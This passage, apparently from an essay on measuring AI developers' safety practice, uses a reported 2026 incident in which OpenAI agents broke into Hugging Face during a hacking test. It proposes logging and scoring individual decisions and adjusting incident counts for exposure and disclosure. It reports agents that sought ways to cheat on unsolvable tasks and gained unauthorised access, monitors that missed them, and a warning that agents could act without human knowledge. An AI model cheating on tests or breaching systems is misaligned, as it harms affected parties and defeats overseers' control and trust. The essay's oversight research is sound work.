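| July 8–13 | Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning did not cover these tests | Share of high-risk tests with monitoring |

These are mostly failures to follow up on known problems. People or software detected the problem at least twice before the break-in, the first time about six weeks earlier. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors.

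Someone could also have checked whether the test's tasks could be solved. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The test's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible. An agent that can't succeed honestly and rarely gives up is more likely to look for a way to cheat.

The indicator in the index closest to this incident is on internal monitoring and control, in the existential safety domain. OpenAI got a D+ in that domain, its lowest grade in any, but no company did better. An outsider could have learned from the index that OpenAI was weak in this area, but had no reason to expect trouble at OpenAI sooner than at its rivals. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that only a small number of staff worked with the model that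 drove the attack, so the institute's advice to assess risks before broad internal use wouldn't have covered it.

The warnings are easy to pick out in hindsight. OpenAI's technical report concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter account says "should have". Judging the advice of June 27 fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts came to nothing. Suppose there are 100 alerts a year, one of which leads to a $10 million break-in, and pausing a test costs $50,000. Pausing every time would cost $5 million and prevent $10 million of damage, so it would be the right policy even though 99 of the pauses would be unnecessary. If each pause cost $200,000, the total would be $20 million. Letting the tests continue would then be the better policy, and the break-in would not show that the decision was wrong.

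The outside review can't settle this because it studied how the agents behaved, and the only detailed account of the decisions made by OpenAI's staff is the company's own. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to look only at July 7–13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues give the agreed period as June 26 to July 13, but almost all their data came from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes, and OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The findings about the agents deserve more credit than they got from a commenter on the LessWrong forum's version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, who objected that a report on those terms can't be called independent. The reviewers took no payment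 and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. However, they left much of the analysis of about 1,300 transcripts to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and could check only part of that work by hand.

### Scoring decisions instead of companies

A company grade can't separate the choice to keep a test running on June 27 from the choice to restart on July 7, or either of them from a careful decision by another team at OpenAI. A fairer test would score each decision separately:

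1. Developers log every decision of certain types before its result is known, such as giving staff a new model, starting a hacking test, restarting work after an alert or releasing a model to customers. Decisions to wait go into the log too.
2. An outside body locks the documents on the day of the decision. Two people score them separately, without the company's name where possible and without anything written later.
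3. A different team, which can't see the scores, checks for 90 days whether any agent linked to the decision got into a system without permission. Such precursor events count even if they do no damage, but several break-ins from one fault count as one event.
4. Before any scoring starts, the researchers publish their forecast, their method and the result that would prove them wrong.

The index shows why the documents need to be locked. Its evidence stops at June 3, but its introduction discusses the US government's June 12 order against Claude Fable 5. Some contributors clearly knew about later events, and readers can't tell whether that knowledge affected any grades.

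The published forecast might be that decisions in the lower-scoring half will lead to twice as many precursor events as those in the upper half. It should appear alongside a second forecast based only on how dangerous each decision looked beforehand. If the process scores don't predict precursor events better than that second forecast, a regulator could ignore them and watch the most dangerous projects.

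Overall accuracy would be a poor way to compare the two forecasts. Suppose good process halves the chance of a precursor event from 20% to 10%, and half of all decisions have good process. A forecaster who ignores process would give every decision a 15% chance, for an average squared error of 0.1275 (0.15 × 0.85). Using process lowers the error only to 0.125, because most decisions lead to no event either way. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might dismiss process as an indicator, even though the risk is twice as high without good process.

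### Adjusting for hazard exposure

Raw counts of incidents mix up how dangerous a company's work is, how well it manages the danger and how much it reveals. In simplified form,

public incidents = exposure × incident rate × share found × share disclosed

Exposure could be the number of hours that agents spend working. Alder is again the careful developer and Birch the careless one.

| | Alder | Birch |
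|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours in a year | 20 million | 4 million |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Actual incidents | 10 | 6 |
| Share found | 80% | 50% |
| Share of those disclosed | 75% | 33% |
| **Public incidents** | **6** | **1** |
| **Public incidents per million agent-hours** | **0.30** | **0.25** |

Birch's agents are three times as likely as Alder's to cause an incident in an hour of work, but Alder has six times as many public incidents. Dividing public incidents by hours worked removes most of the gap but still makes Alder look slightly worse. The comparison is accurate only after also adjusting for what each company finds and discloses.

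A researcher could estimate the share of break-ins that Birch finds by planting harmless simulated ones. If Birch's monitors catch 10 out of 20, they probably miss about half of the real ones too. She would have to compare the company's internal log with its public reports to learn the share of logged break-ins that Birch disclosed.

An hour of work by a strong hacking model is more dangerous than an hour by a weak one, so a fair test should also compare decisions about models of similar ability. This is difficult to do across companies because there may be no careless developer with a model as capable as Anthropic's, in which case statistical adjustment could not make up for the missing comparison.

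A researcher should measure exposure from the plan that went to the reviewers and ignore what happened after they saw it. Suppose Alder's review board approves a test only after cutting off its internet access. If she adjusts for internet access during the test, she will compare Alder's test with other offline tests and give the board no credit for cutting off access.

### How many decisions would it take?

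A test needs about 200 decisions in each group, or 400 in total, to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a 20% risk from a 10% risk. That would be about 44 decisions a year from each of nine developers, which seems feasible.

But decisions at one company resemble each other, because they share managers, tools and habits. Write *N* for the number of decisions, *k* for the number of companies and *ρ* for the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between companies. If each company contributes equally, *N* decisions are worth only

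*N* / (1 + (*N*/*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With nine companies and a *ρ* of just 0.05, 400 decisions are worth about 126. Adding more decisions doesn't solve the problem, because the number can never exceed *k*/*ρ*, which here is 180. A study that compares good companies with bad ones would therefore never have enough data, however long it ran.

Comparing decisions within each company avoids this limit. It also helps with differences in disclosure, since the same monitors and lawyers deal with both careful and careless decisions. But such a study could show that outside review makes a launch at Alder safer without showing whether Alder is safer than Birch.

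Companies also give their most dangerous projects the most careful review, so a simple comparison within Alder might find more incidents after careful reviews even if those reviews help. Adjusting for danger helps if someone rated it beforehand, but random assignment would be better. If Alder has enough staff to give a second review to only half of its medium-risk tests, it could choose that half by lottery. Any large difference in later incidents would then probably be due to the second review. Dangerous tests that clearly need a second review should get one without a lottery.

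### Where the records could come from

Outsiders can't run this test with public documents, but several new arrangements could give them some of what they need.

Embedded evaluators are the best match for a fair test because they could lock documents on the day of a decision. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Short visits are a weak substitute. The Hugging Face reviewers planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they went back twice and substantially expanded and revised their report each time. Longer access would help only if evaluators could read alerts, objections and approvals as well as test the models.

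Inside access has already produced one useful warning. METR concluded from its study of the four companies that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start operating without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). It published the study in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. METR directly assessed the models and how the companies monitored them, which is closer to Hopkins's idea of measuring whether controls work than to grading companies for having policies.

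Outside auditors could check the log for missing decisions and compare internal incidents with public ones. Illinois's SB 315 provides for such audits, and the Future of Life Institute lists it among state laws that are in force or due to take effect. Auditors usually arrive after the fact, so they would be more useful for verifying outcomes than for scoring decisions without knowing their outcomes. They could do either only if companies had kept dated records from the start.

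The White House accord of September 29 covers internal controls and outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to NDTV Profit. xAI's signature could matter most to a researcher, because the company scored low in the index and didn't answer the index's survey. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so xAI could still refuse to share the records.

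Legal investigations may provide documents sooner. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and other states have asked the company to preserve its internal records, as Axios reported in August. These records could show what staff knew on June 27. But investigators seek records after something has gone wrong, so the documents would cover hardly any of the ordinary decisions that a fair test needs for comparison.

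If developers started a shared log in January 2027 and recorded 400 decisions that year, the last 90-day check would end in March 2028. The first results could follow that spring.
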